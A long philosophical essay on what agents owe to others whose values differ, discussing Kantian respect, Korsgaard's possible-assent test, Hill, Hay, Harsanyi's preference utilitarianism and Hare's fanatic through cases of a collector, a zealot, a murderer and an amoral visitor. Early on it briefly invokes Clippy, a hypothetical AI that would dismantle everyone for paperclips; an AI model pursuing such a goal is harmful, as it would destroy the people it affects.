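# Moral obligations to agents whose values differ from one's own

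## What the question is, and three cases to test the answers

The question is what an agent owes to someone whose values it does not share, finds pointless or thinks evil. An agent is any being that has aims and acts on them, whether a human, an imagined alien or an AI system. Its values are the things it ultimately cares about, as opposed to the things it wants only as a means. The disagreements at issue here are those that could remain after both sides had agreed on the facts. Two parents who argue over a medicine may both care only about their child's health, in which case they disagree about the medicine and not about values.

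Everyday moral advice works best when disagreements about values are small. "Help your neighbour" is clear enough when the neighbour wants food or a doctor. It is less clear when he wants to spend his life on something you consider a waste, and it may not apply at all when he wants to hurt somebody.

### Four things one agent may owe another

Clippy is a hypothetical AI system that wants only paperclips and would take everyone apart for the material. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks humans should treat agents with other values better than Clippy would. His list of what this involves is a useful start: not killing or enslaving them, helping them on their own terms when doing so requires little sacrifice, treating them with respect and dignity, and giving their preferences some weight in one's decisions.

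Carlsmith groups all this under "niceness", but a person can provide some of it without the rest. A charity can feed people while humiliating them. A judge can coerce a burglar by sending him to prison, yet treat him with respect throughout. The four items also differ in how much they demand, and philosophers who agree about one often disagree about another.

Not killing and not coercing are negative duties, and helping is a positive duty. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, takes these terms from Salmond's *Jurisprudence*, a work of legal theory, and applies them to ethics. A negative duty is a duty to refrain from doing something to people, such as killing or robbing them. A positive duty is a duty to do something for them, such as looking after one's children. Foot extends the second term to cover charity, though she admits that people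 hardly owe some acts of charity.

Her main claim is that the two do not weigh the same. She imagines the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between a track with five men on it and a track with one. Whatever he does he will injure someone, so he has negative duties on both sides, and he should do the least injury he can. Now take a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The numbers may be the same, one life against five, but the judge would have to inflict an injury in order to bring aid. Foot thinks that nothing about the driver settles what the judge may do. Even the strictest positive duties give way here: a parent may not commit murder to get food for starving children. (Her line does not run between acting and doing nothing. A man can murder his child by letting it starve, as she points out.)

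If Foot is right, a stranger with unintelligible aims could have a very strong claim against being killed and almost no claim on anyone's savings. Someone who judges acts only by their outcomes will not accept this difference in strength, and will need another reason to leave the stranger alone.

Respect is harder to place, because the word covers at least two attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) sets out a distinction that Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. Appraisal respect is thinking well of someone's character or conduct. Nobody can owe that to everyone, since not everyone has a good character. Recognition respect is giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that the other is a person. People mean this kind when they say that everybody deserves respect, and they often tie it to dignity, the worth someone has as a person, regardless of merit.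 One can show recognition respect to an enemy. Some philosophers think that people who commit terrible crimes forfeit their claim to it, while others think that even a torturer keeps it. Philosophers also disagree about what it demands. Some see it as a set of limits, such as not humiliating people or interfering with their choices. Others add positive duties, such as trying to see the world from the other person's point of view.

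The remaining issue is the weight that one agent gives to another's aims. Carlsmith claims that if aliens do not want to die, that is already a pro tanto reason not to kill them, meaning a reason that has weight but can lose to a stronger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but that will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. If the embarrassment matters more, one ought to keep quiet, but the joke's being funny still counts as a reason to tell it. Similarly, an agent who gives weight to another's aims needs a better reason to act against them than if the other did not have those aims, but does not have to serve them.

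### Owing something to someone

There is a further distinction that applies to all four. Some duties are duties *to* a particular person, and others merely concern that person.

Michael Thompson gives the example of a woman called Sylvia in *What is it to Wrong Someone?* It would be wrong to kill Sylvia for being ahead of you on the waiting list for law school. It would be just as wrong to kill her for her organs, even if they would save five patients. According to Thompson, common sense holds that it would still be wrong if her death were the only way to stop a tyrant from murdering several other people. If murder were wrong only because murders are bad events, killing Sylvia in this last case should be permissible, since there would be fewer murders. It seems to be wrong because you owe it to Sylvia not to kill her, and you would wrong *her* if you did.

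Thompson suggests that someone who lies to a prying person may have reason to be ashamed without having wronged that person, who is "the occasion, not the victim" of the lapse. The liar may have had a duty of honesty that involved the other person, but that person has no special complaint.

Duties to help can be directed in this way too, as negative duties can. Help is not always just a general good deed that happens to benefit someone. In an example from de Kenessey (2019), you are drowning and I have a life preserver handy, so I owe it to you to throw it. If I did not, you could complain, and your complaint would differ from that of a shocked bystander.

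Suppose a town leaves an odious man unharmed only because violence would upset the neighbours. He is safe, but nobody has acknowledged owing him anything. If the neighbours stopped minding, he would have no complaint of his own against being harmed. A theory of what we owe to agents with other values therefore has to explain both what we should do and who can complain when we fail to do it.

### The collector, the zealot and the murderer

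"Different values" describes very different people, and a rule that sounds sensible for one can be absurd for another. Three cases help distinguish them.

The collector spends everything he owns on paperclips that are worthless to others. Carlsmith imagines a similar community of kind, law-abiding humans who want, above all, to use their own resources to make paperclips. They stack the boxes in their gardens and garages, or in warehouses if they are richer. The collector is like them, except that he doesn't mind who made his paperclips. He asks his neighbours only to let him keep his boxes, though he may run out of money.

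The zealot wants everyone to live by his creed. Carlsmith calls this a meddling preference, a preference about what others do within their own sphere. The zealot may love his neighbours and worry about their souls, but unlike the collector, he cannot have all he wants while others live as they please.

The murderer wants one particular man dead, and would not be content if the man merely moved away. His aim is evil, meaning that its object is, or requires, a grave wrong to others. Carlsmith insists on distinguishing actively evil preferences from merely meaningless ones. The distinction is easy to overlook because the strangeness of an aim is a poor guide to whether it is evil. The murderer's motive might be jealousy, which everybody understands, while the harmless collector's motive is close to incomprehensible.

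Real people can fit more than one of these types. A zealot whose creed requires killing heretics has both an evil aim and a meddling one.

### Aim, conduct and method

So far the cases describe only what each man wants, not whether he acts on it or what methods he uses. A man can wish his rival dead for thirty years and never act on the wish. People with the same aim can also use very different methods. The collector might steal his paperclips. The zealot might only preach and hand out pamphlets, which leaves his listeners free to walk away, or he might win an election and make his creed compulsory, which is coercion even if he does it politely. Only the murderer has no decent method open to him, because what he wants is itself wrong.

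Christine Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* (1986) gives an unusually clear answer to how far our treatment of people should depend on their aims and how far on their methods. It discusses Kant's example of a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. Korsgaard assumes that he hides his purpose, since he would hardly expect an answer otherwise. She argues that you may lie to him, because he is a deceiver and you may resist his deception. We may resist liars and people who use force, she writes, "because of their methods, not because of their purposes." She counts it a merit of this argument that it does not permit anyone to lie to people, or attack them, just because their purposes seem bad. Such a rule protects the zealot with his pamphlets, and also his opponents, whose purposes seem bad to him.

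Korsgaard acknowledges, though, that the rule has awkward results. Suppose the man at the door is a philanthropist who pretends to be taking a survey so that he can find suitable people to give money to. He is a deceiver too, so by the same argument she cannot show that it is impermissible to lie to him and take the money. The difference is that there are two good reasons to lie to the murderer: the intended victim needs help, and self-respect tells against letting one's honesty become a tool for evil. Neither applies to the philanthropist. So even in a theory where the caller's method settles whether one may resist him, his aim bears on whether one should.

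In a footnote, Korsgaard says she thinks that if the murderer openly announced his intention, the person at the door could refuse to answer but could not lie, unless the murderer tried to force an answer. This is harder to accept, because the murderer would gain so much protection just by being candid. This difficulty suggests that what he is about to do to the victim, and not only how he treats the person at the door, should count in deciding what that person may do to him.

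### Two rules that fail

The three cases rule out two simple answers. The more generous one is to adopt other agents' values as one's own. Neighbours who adopted the collector's values would sell their own houses to buy him paperclips. Neighbours of two zealots with opposed creeds could not adopt both creeds. Anyone who adopted the murderer's aim would help him commit the murder. Preference utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together, comes close to this answer, and Carlsmith rejects it partly because of what it would require us to do for paperclip-lovers and sadists.

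Weighting each aim by how strongly the person holds it does not rescue the rule, because the collector may want his next box more than most people want their dinner. T. M. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, calls a standard for comparing people's claims subjective if it rests solely on their preferences, and holds that such standards give verdicts about urgency that clash badly with our intuitions. We seem to use objective standards instead. Scanlon admits that the reasons for doing so look inconclusive and possibly circular, so the collector is not quite refuted, but the collector has not shown that his neighbours must go hungry for him either.

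The harsh answer is to ignore other agents' values altogether. This works in some cases. Stealing the collector's boxes is theft, whether or not anyone else cares about paperclips. The trouble comes where no right is at stake. Suppose a neighbour is about to throw out a jar of old paperclips and could just as easily give it to the collector. If the collector's values count for nothing, they give the neighbour no reason to do so, but they seem to give at least a small one. (Perhaps his pleasure counts, rather than his aim as such.) Or suppose the zealot comes to dinner and his host, who thinks the creed is nonsense, slips forbidden meat into the stew. The meat does the zealot no harm, but the host has treated him badly. Even the murderer wants things other than a death. He may want a letter to reach his daughter, and the harsh answer would ignore that too.

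The murderer's wish for the death itself may have some weight that other reasons always defeat, or it may have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* explains the difference with promises. A promise to visit one's mother is a reason to go, though a stronger reason may outweigh it. If someone extracted a promise by coercion, the coercion may disable it, so that the promise is no reason at all. A case in which the other reasons are tied can test the murderer's wish. A rescuer can reach only one of two drowning strangers, and nothing distinguishes them except that the murderer, who will never hear of the matter, wants one of them dead. If his wish had any weight, it would break the tie, and the rescuer should let the one the murderer wants dead drown. That is very hard to believe. The wish therefore seems to be disabled and not merely outweighed, though someone who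 thinks that every preference counts must disagree.

### Five positions

Philosophers have taken roughly five positions between adopting others' values and ignoring them, and these can be combined. The first is that agents are owed respect whatever they happen to want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant based equal respect on each person's self-governing reason. A second position, based on concern for others, is that how their lives go, or whether they get what they want, gives everyone else reasons to act. A third is that agents with different values owe each other what they have agreed to, or what they could reasonably agree to. Defenders of toleration hold a fourth, that people should refrain from interfering with much that they object to and leave each agent a sphere in which to live by its own values. Others hold that the right values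 should prevail, so that if another agent's values are mistaken, that is itself a reason to keep those values from shaping the world.

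## Respect for persons whatever their aims

Kant's ethics explains what one agent owes another without starting from what the other wants. The most relevant rule is the formula of humanity, from Kant's *Groundwork* (1785), which requires treating humanity, in yourself and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. Because of the word "merely", a passenger who uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home wrongs her only if he treats her as nothing more than that.

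As Korsgaard explains, Kant uses "humanity" here to mean the capacity to determine one's ends by rational choice, not the human species. Anyone who can notice a desire, consider whether to act on it and adopt a goal has this capacity, whatever the goal. In *Dignity and Respect*, Paul Formosa points out that the formula covers all rational beings, and that Kant was thinking of possible inhabitants of other planets.

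According to Formosa, the existence of persons as "ends" gives us reasons to treat them respectfully, but this formula does not require anyone to increase their number, and three people do not have three times the dignity of one. For a similar reason, Ralf Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, prefers to speak of humanity's status rather than its value. Citizenship is a status in this sense, because a person either has it or lacks it and nobody tries to maximise it.

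The collector settled on paperclips and his neighbour on a garden. Their aims differ, but their claim to respect rests on the capacity for choice, which they share. Korsgaard reasons that a person who treats his own reason for acting as stronger than anyone else's exactly similar reason is acting as though its being *his* gave it special weight. On Kant's view, his needs and desires get their force as reasons from his power of rational choice, which other people have too.

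Respecting people whatever their aims does not make every aim good. Thomas Hill's *Respect for Humanity* (1994), two Tanner Lectures given at Stanford, defends a version of Kant's view but warns that a thing does not become valuable, or something others must supply, just because somebody values it. Also, if all I notice is that my humanity is precious *to me*, nothing follows about yours.

Hill thinks a better defence starts from conscientious people's belief that they must do certain things whether or not they feel like it. Their reason for doing so has to come from principles that people could justify to one another if they deliberated as equals, because the demands of a tradition, a law or a god would not alone give reasonable people outside that tradition or faith such a reason. Anyone who thinks about morality in this way has already given every other person a say in it. The argument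 will not persuade someone who believes he has no duties, but it does not rely on intuitions about the splendour of human reason.

### The test of possible assent

Kant writes that the victim of a lying promise "cannot possibly assent" to the liar's way of acting towards him, and cannot share the end of the action. Korsgaard turns these remarks into a test of whether somebody is treating another person merely as a means. She insists on the word "cannot", because it would not be enough to ask whether the victim *would* object. A thief might steal something its owner was planning to give him. This is still theft, even though the owner may not mind and both of them wanted the thief to have it.

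Her main example is a man who asks a friend for a loan and promises to repay it next week, knowing he will not. A friend who believes him cannot assent to what he is doing, because she thinks she is agreeing to a loan and does not know he won't repay it.

The harder case is the one in which she sees through him and wants him to have the money anyway. Even then she does not accept a false promise, because knowing that it is false turns the transaction into something else. If she tells him to forget the nonsense about next week and take the money, she is giving him a handout. If she says nothing and hands it over, she is only pretending to accept his promise.

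Korsgaard concludes that a person can assent to an action only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it. An action fails this test if it could not take place when the other person knew about it and could stop it. Deception removes the knowledge and coercion the power, and both prevent the other person from choosing the end. For example, a friend who lends a man money may believe that she is helping him to have it for a week, when he means to keep it. She might not have minded giving it to him, but she had no chance to decide.

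This test does not depend on the victim's aims, so it protects people whose aims seem worthless or wrong. It explains, for instance, why it was wrong to slip forbidden meat into the zealot's stew. The trick works only as long as he does not know about it, and he is the one wronged because the host took a decision that belonged to him. The test also restrains the zealot. In Korsgaard's account of Kant, someone who thinks that another person is acting wrongly may argue with her but may not trick or force her, even if her judgement is poor.

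The test may be too strict. Kant's ideal of frankness counts even against tidying up an anecdote to get the reaction one wants. A surprise party depends on the guest's ignorance, yet few guests feel wronged by it. Replying that the guest would gladly have agreed to such surprises appeals to what she *would* accept, which the test was meant to avoid. Korsgaard herself treats the standard as an ideal that needs special principles for dealing with evil, such as a murderer at the door. It seems safer to treat failing the test as a strong pro tanto reason against an action than as proof that the action is wrong.

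The ban on using people merely as means does not explain why it is wrong to walk past a drowning stranger, since the passer-by has not used the stranger. Formosa therefore divides Kant's formula of humanity into two principles. The ban on using people merely as means yields strict duties, such as the duty not to lie. The requirement to treat people as ends yields looser duties to develop and aid people's rational capacities, including a duty to help others with their permissible aims.

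### Contempt and mockery

The collector's neighbours could leave his boxes alone and never lie to him, yet still treat him as a fool. Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals* also forbids treating him this way. Korsgaard describes the duty as a generous attitude towards other people's thoughts and motives. One should assume that a person has thought about his beliefs and actions and, wherever one can, that he has thought sensibly.

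This rules out slander, mockery and dismissing somebody's mistakes as absurd. Kant says one should suppose that there is some truth in even a bad judgement, and look for it. The neighbours would have to ask what the collector sees in his paperclips before dismissing his interest in them. They owe him this even if he is unlikely to have good reasons, because the duty does not depend on how often odd people turn out to be right.

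Formosa distinguishes contempt from wrongs such as theft by its purpose. A thief usually wants the money, and any disrespect he shows his victim is incidental, whereas the main purpose of showing contempt is to express an attitude. This helps explain how contempt can wrong a person who loses nothing else by it.

Kant extends the duty of respect to vicious people. He says that criticism of a man's vices must never become complete contempt or deny him all moral worth. Denying him all moral worth would imply that he could never improve, and Kant holds that a human being can never lose all predisposition to good. So one may tell a murderer that he has done something vile, but not that he is incapable of anything better. The argument depends on this claim about human nature, so it gives readers who doubt the claim about some people little reason to respect them.

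### Hill's middle way

Hill's first lecture applies the Kantian idea to disagreements between cultures. He wants a position between a moralism that would impose all our values on everyone and a relativism that would accept any practice, however cruel, in the name of diversity.

He begins by correcting Kantians who write as though people invented their aims. For the most part, people *find* things valuable, in a culture they did not choose and often together with others. The members of an orchestra, for example, want to play Beethoven's Seventh well themselves, with one another, and not merely to have somebody play it well. Some commitments, which the philosopher Bernard Williams called ground projects, matter so much to a person that they might not care to live without them.

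Respect for people who come by their values in this way requires more than leaving them alone. Hill argues for a presumption against interfering with innocent projects, some willingness to help with them, and a serious effort to understand why they matter to the people who have them. If collecting paperclips is the collector's ground project, a neighbour who thinks he could easily switch to stamps has not understood what she would be asking him to give up. Respect also rules out dismissing people as responsive only to power, bribery and manipulation.

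Respecting people whatever their aims does not require approving of foot-binding or wife burning. Hill points out that a thorough relativist can say almost nothing against a dominant group that values keeping weaker people down, except that he and his friends dislike it. Refusing to judge people from another culture is also disrespectful to them, because it assumes their upbringing has fixed their values and they cannot respond to moral criticism. One should therefore condemn practices that treat a class of people with deep contempt, but only after trying hard to understand those practices, and should try to change them in ways that treat the people involved as moral agents.

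This is sensible, but it leaves many decisions open. People should respect projects that are compatible with respect for everyone else, and much of the disagreement between cultures is about which projects those are. Hill acknowledges that his principles can conflict. For example, a person may identify deeply with a traditional role in a culture whose practices show contempt for women. Hill suggests settling such conflicts case by case.

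### Whether people can forfeit respect

In the second lecture, Hill asks why one should respect people who refuse to respect others. He thinks Darwall's distinction doesn't settle the question. On that distinction, a murderer has no merit to admire, but he is still owed recognition respect because he has the status of a human being. Hill replies that an aristocrat could say dukes deserve special honour by definition, and one could still ask whether a particular scoundrel deserved to count as a duke. Corrupt doctors and presidents can lose the respect that goes with their positions, so we still need a reason why a sufficiently wicked man couldn't lose the respect that goes with being human.

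Hill answers by imagining people choosing moral principles for the world as it is. They have an equal say, and each cares to some degree about everyone. They know that luck has much to do with who turns to crime, that people they love may do so, and that courts make mistakes and officials abuse their powers. If they adopted the principle that serious offenders forfeit all respect, it would eventually authorise treating some innocent people with utter contempt.

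Hill then describes how such treatment has included branding, heads on pikes, refusal of burial, and prison guards who ignore rapes and beatings. These practices express a collective will to deny that the victim's existence has any worth left, and few people could keep their self-respect when faced with that. He thinks that nobody choosing principles for everyone would risk such treatment without a very strong reason.

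Hill argues that society can protect itself while still respecting wrongdoers. People can defend themselves without using more force than they need. A state can punish criminals after a fair trial, allow appeals, and run prisons without gratuitous degradation. Even loud, angry blame can address someone as capable of understanding it, unlike the conditioning used to train pigeons and rats. Hill even doubts the old advice to condemn the sin and never the sinner, because refusing to blame a person for anything excludes them from ordinary moral relationships.

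Part of this argument depends on luck and error, so it gives the criminal a less absolute claim than Kant does. If the courts never made a mistake, the danger to innocent people would disappear, though the deliberators' concern for the guilty would remain. Hill also sets aside Hitler and Attila the Hun as poor test cases because their psychology is so hard to understand. That is a large exception, since a sceptic would mention these people first. But Hill concludes only that offenders cannot lose *all* respect. A criminal may forfeit particular rights, such as the right to vote, and whether he can lose the right not to be killed is a separate matter.

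Defenders of the Kantian view also have to address passages in which Kant writes as though people could throw away their worth. If people deserve respect because of their dignity, and can destroy that dignity, they can apparently stop deserving respect. Carol Hay's *Respect-Worthiness and Dignity* (2012) collects these passages. In one, Kant says that a man who fails in his duty to himself "loses worth absolutely", and in another that a liar has less worth than a mere thing. Almost all of them concern wrongs that people do to themselves, and Kant counts lying among these because the liar misuses his own power of communication.

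Hay avoids this conclusion by separating dignity from the claim to respect. She discusses Tralala, a character in Hubert Selby's *Last Exit to Brooklyn* who robs drunken soldiers and spits on a sobbing man whom her friends have beaten almost to death. At the end of the story a gang rapes her and leaves her for dead. Hay thinks Tralala has lost something of great value by living as she did, but that nothing she could have done would justify what the men did to her.

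Hay uses "dignity" more narrowly than usual, to mean a worth that people have insofar as they act morally. The claim to be treated as an end rests instead on the mere capacity to set and pursue ends by reason, which a living person can hardly lose. In Darwall's terms, Tralala may forfeit appraisal respect but keeps her right to recognition respect.

This gives the right result for Tralala, but it is a strained reading of Kant. Hay admits that Kant repeatedly writes of the "dignity of humanity". Kant also says in one passage that rational creatures are ends in themselves only through their "personality", his word for our moral nature. Formosa holds more simply that people have this status because they have the *capacity* for morality, whether or not they use it. He and Hay both cite the sentence of the *Groundwork* in which Kant ascribes dignity to morality and to "humanity insofar as it is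 capable of morality". The word "capable" seems to favour Formosa, although he has to treat the passages about thrown-away worth as exaggerations.

Who is right matters little in practice for vicious human beings, provided that they could still act morally, but it matters a great deal for an agent that could not.

### Agents that reason but have no capacity for morality

Suppose a visitor from another planet makes long and clever plans but is entirely unmoved by moral reasons. It isn't cruel, and it may want only a shed full of paperclips. Does it have the same claim as the collector?

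Formosa shows in *Kant on the Limits of Human Evil* that Kant used the word "devil" in more than one sense when he said that no human being could be one. Sometimes he meant a being whose reason was evil, so that it could not formulate a moral demand. Kant thought this idea contradictory because we use the same faculty of reason to work out how to get what we want and what morality requires. A being that could not reason about morality could not reason about how to get what it wanted either. It would be unable to weigh its desires and choose between them, so it would not be a free agent. Formosa notes that this holds only if one accepts Kant's account of agency. Someone who thinks planning is a skill unrelated to morality will see no contradiction.

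At other times Kant meant a being so devoted to evil that it was never tempted to do anything else. Such a being is conceivable, but Formosa argues that no human is like that, just as no human is so good as never to be tempted.

The visitor instead resembles what Formosa calls a rational amoralist, who understands that some principles would suit everybody but asks what he would gain by following them. Kant allowed for this possibility when he wrote that a being may have reason that cannot by itself move it to act. He thought no human is an extreme case of this, because all humans have a predisposition to personality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* lists with the predispositions to animality and humanity as part of everyone's basic motivation. Kant's reassurance does not apply to the visitor, which never had the predisposition that human amoralists have failed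 to develop.

The visitor fits Hay's definition of humanity because it sets ends and pursues them by reason, and others can deceive or force it as they can anyone else. But her reason for respecting humanity seems to exclude the visitor. She argues that the capacity to set ends commands respect because it makes moral action possible, which it does not do in the visitor. Formosa's view excludes the visitor from the start because it bases the status on moral capacity.

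The result is awkward if we compare the visitor with a spiteful human being. Formosa argues that people can choose evil because it is evil, since the moral law humiliates their self-conceit and they may come to hate it. Someone who hates the law in this way must recognise its authority, so he still has the capacity for morality and keeps his full claim to respect, while the harmless visitor, who merely wants its shed, may have none. This is consistent with the principle that respect does not depend on aims, but it is not what most people would expect from it.

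Hill faces the same problem with sociopaths. He concedes that if some people are utterly unable to respond to moral considerations, his arguments give no reason to respect them as fellow authors of moral principles. But he doubts that we know this about anyone. The evidence shows that sociopaths *do not* restrain themselves by familiar moral principles, but not that they *cannot*. Perhaps they have encountered moral talk mainly as a way of manipulating people. Their resistance to therapy does not prove inability either, because therapists are not trained to engage clients as equals in sincere moral argument.

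Hill adds that people have often been disastrously wrong about who has the capacity for morality. Greeks thought barbarians incapable of virtue, and Europeans thought the same of Africans. He considers it worse to deny respect wrongly than to grant it wrongly, because the first error excludes a responsible person from the moral community, while the second only makes us observe unnecessary scruples. He concludes that we should presume that nearly every functioning adult has this capacity. Unnecessary scruples could be harmful if the agent were dangerous, but respect as Hill understands it does not require trusting the untrustworthy or giving up self-defence.

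Although his examples are all human, the argument also gives the visitor some protection. People readily mistake the unfamiliar for the incapable, and a mind from another planet would be very unfamiliar. However, the argument supports only a presumption that the visitor is capable, and good enough evidence about how the visitor's mind worked would defeat it.

Even then, it might be wrong to treat the visitor however we like. In discussing animals, Hill argues that even if only moral agents have duties, it does not follow that only they matter. People choosing moral principles could have good reason to forbid causing needless suffering to creatures that will never understand those principles. So if the visitor can suffer, they could forbid tormenting it, out of concern for its welfare rather than respect for it as an equal. If it cannot suffer, any moral claim it has must come from the mere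 fact that it wants something.

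## Giving weight to others' welfare and preferences

Even if the amoral visitor has no claim to respect in Kant's sense, things can still go well or badly for it, and utilitarians think this is enough to make it matter. They hold that one should do whatever brings about the most good overall, giving equal weight to equal gains and losses. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, divide the theory into three claims. How good a state of affairs is depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. To compare two states, one adds up everyone's welfare in each. The right choice of actions, rules or institutions depends on the states they lead to. None of these claims requires an agent to be virtuous or have respectable aims for its welfare to count, so the theory initially gives the paperclip collector's welfare the same weight as his neighbours'.

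Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is, and the disagreement matters for people with unusual values. Hedonists think that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well. Jeremy Bentham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called pain and pleasure mankind's "two sovereign masters". Preference utilitarians think welfare is getting what one wants. Suppose a neighbour steals the collector's paperclips and fills the sealed boxes with gravel. If the collector never opens them, he is as happy as before, so a hedonist can find no harm to him, but a preference utilitarian can, because the collector wanted paperclips and no longer has any.

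J. J. C. Smart describes an extreme case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams. A man does a full day's work, then comes home and spends a few contented hours stimulating his brain with electrodes, with no ill effects. Smart thinks a pure hedonist would have to welcome a society in which most people spent most of their time this way. He adds that people might dislike the prospect now, because they want to write a book or get into a cricket team, and still be perfectly contented once they were electrode operators. By a hedonist's standard, then, giving the zealot electrodes could benefit him greatly, even if he lost all interest in his creed.

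The economist John Harsanyi (1992), in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, objects that people want real success and real love, and would not settle for an undetectable illusion of either. Pleasure also often depends on an earlier desire, as when fans enjoy their team's victory because they already wanted it to win. And some people knowingly choose the more painful option. Harsanyi mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly. A friend who cared only about how Freud felt would have urged him to take the drugs.

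### Harsanyi's argument

Harsanyi had set out his own version of preference utilitarianism in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, an essay of 1977 that Sen and Williams reprinted. It begins with a way of telling moral judgements from selfish ones. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because it made him rich is not making a moral judgement. He would be making one if he chose between capitalism and socialism on the assumption that he had an equal chance of ending up in any position in either society. If a society has n people, with levels of utility U₁ to Uₙ, he has a chance of 1/n of getting each level, and the utility he should expect is:

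W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Harsanyi concludes that a rational person would choose the society with the highest average utility. As long as the number of people stays the same, that society also has the highest total utility.

Harsanyi also argues for a similar result from weaker assumptions. Suppose that everyone's preferences are consistent in the way decision theory requires, and so are the preferences of someone making moral judgments. Suppose also that this judge prefers A to B whenever somebody prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, which economists call the Pareto principle. He proved that the judge must then rank societies by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If the judge treats everybody alike, the weights are equal.

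All this requires comparing one person's utility with another's. According to Harsanyi, we do this by imagining ourselves in the other person's place, with their tastes and upbringing, and assuming that, apart from such differences, they would react much as we would. No observation can confirm this assumption, but he points out that we already rely on it when we believe that other people have feelings at all.

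This defence is reasonable for human beings because they are so alike, but it helps much less with the visitor. Harsanyi treats willingness to take risks as a sign of how much someone cares, but the risks the visitor would take to get its shed full of paperclips would only show how strongly it wants them compared with other things it wants. If it feels nothing, it is hard to say what would make its wish for paperclips stronger or weaker than a hungry man's wish for dinner.

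Harsanyi then has to say which preferences go into the sum. Under his principle of *preference autonomy*, only a person's own wants and preferences can ultimately determine what is good or bad for them. The collector's neighbours may consider his life a waste, but their opinion does not make it bad for him.

Harsanyi, however, wants only a person's *true* preferences to count. These are the preferences the person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. His *manifest* preferences are those his behaviour reveals, including any that result from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. For example, a man with pneumonia may ask for drug B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. If he would ask for drug A once he knew the facts, he truly prefers A.

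This correction would remove some evil aims. A jealous man might give up his plan to kill his wife's supposed lover on learning that the man is her brother. But another might know all the facts and still want to kill, and Harsanyi accepts that hostile preferences can be true ones. He therefore also excludes all "clearly antisocial preferences", such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

His reason is that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy. However much goodwill I feel towards X, it cannot oblige me to help X hurt Y out of sheer malice. X remains a member of the moral community, but we exclude the hostile part of his personality when we define the common good. So we count the murderer's wish to get a letter to his daughter, but not his wish for the death.

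### A crowd of onlookers

Suppose a crowd would enjoy watching a man suffer. The torment would lower his utility by 100 units and raise each onlooker's by 1. With 101 onlookers, total utility would rise by 1, so someone who simply adds up utilities should let the torment go ahead. Harsanyi's test, which is to imagine having an equal chance of being each person involved, leads to the same conclusion if the onlookers' enjoyment counts. Someone with 101 chances in 102 of gaining 1 unit, and one chance in 102 of losing 100, can expect to gain 1/102 of a unit.

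One might try to prevent this by giving malicious enjoyment only a hundredth of its normal weight. This delays the problem without removing it, as the change in total utility shows:

| Onlookers | Malice counts in full | Malice counts at a hundredth | Malice does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −50 | −99.5 | −100 |
| 101 | +1 | −98.99 | −100 |
| 10,001 | +9,901 | +0.01 | −100 |

The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) argues in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that if the satisfaction of persecutors counts at all, a high enough ratio of persecutors to victims will justify the persecution. Giving that satisfaction no weight makes the number of persecutors irrelevant.

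Harsanyi's filter excludes the onlookers' preferences only because they are malicious, so it does not protect a victim from a large number of people with ordinary wants. Suppose 101 commuters would each gain 1 unit from a new road and one householder would lose 100. The commuters bear him no ill will, so their preferences count, and the total gain exceeds his loss. That may be acceptable for a road, but the sum would be the same if he lost the 100 units by being tortured and this shortened everyone's journey.

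Smart would not exclude the onlookers' pleasure, since he thinks no pleasure is bad in itself. He imagines a universe with only one sentient being, who falsely believes there are others in terrible pain and is delighted. Smart prefers this universe to an empty one, and also to one in which the same deluded being grieves, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody for him to harm.

Smart admits that the example is repugnant, but thinks he can explain why. If someone had given us an electric shock in childhood whenever we tasted cheese, we would now find cheese disgusting in itself. Similarly, the sadists in our world always do harm, so we have come to loathe their pleasure as well as its results. But conditioning might equally explain our sympathy with victims, on which Smart's own ethics relies. He does not press the point against people who disagree, because he thinks sadism does enough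 damage in practice for everyone to oppose it.

### Hare's fanatic

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare argued that someone who says he *ought* to do something must be willing for everyone to act the same way in the same situation, including when he is on the receiving end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives one of his examples. A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B says that he ought to imprison A, he has to accept that C ought to imprison him, so most people in B's position would withdraw the claim.

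A fanatic may be so sure that debtors deserve a hard time that he is prepared to go to prison himself. A fanatical Nazi would likewise agree that others should kill him if he turned out to be a Jew. In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, Hare (1963) looks for arguments against people who trample on others' interests in pursuit of an ideal, but at this stage his theory had no conclusive reply to a consistent fanatic. According to a 1966 newspaper report, *Ideas Endangering Peace* (Papers Past), he told an audience that no argument could compel a real fanatic to give up fanaticism, but that there were very few of them. He was more worried about less consistent fanatics, such as Nazis and Stalinists, who could control whole nations through propaganda.

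Hare later answered this problem in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, which Sen and Williams also reprinted. He treats an ideal as a kind of desire. A person deciding what everyone ought to do must set aside his own desires while judging, then count them along with those of everyone else affected. An ideal counts the same whoever holds it. The fanatic's willingness to suffer for his ideal is therefore no longer enough to entitle him to impose it. The ideal must outweigh all the desires it would frustrate.

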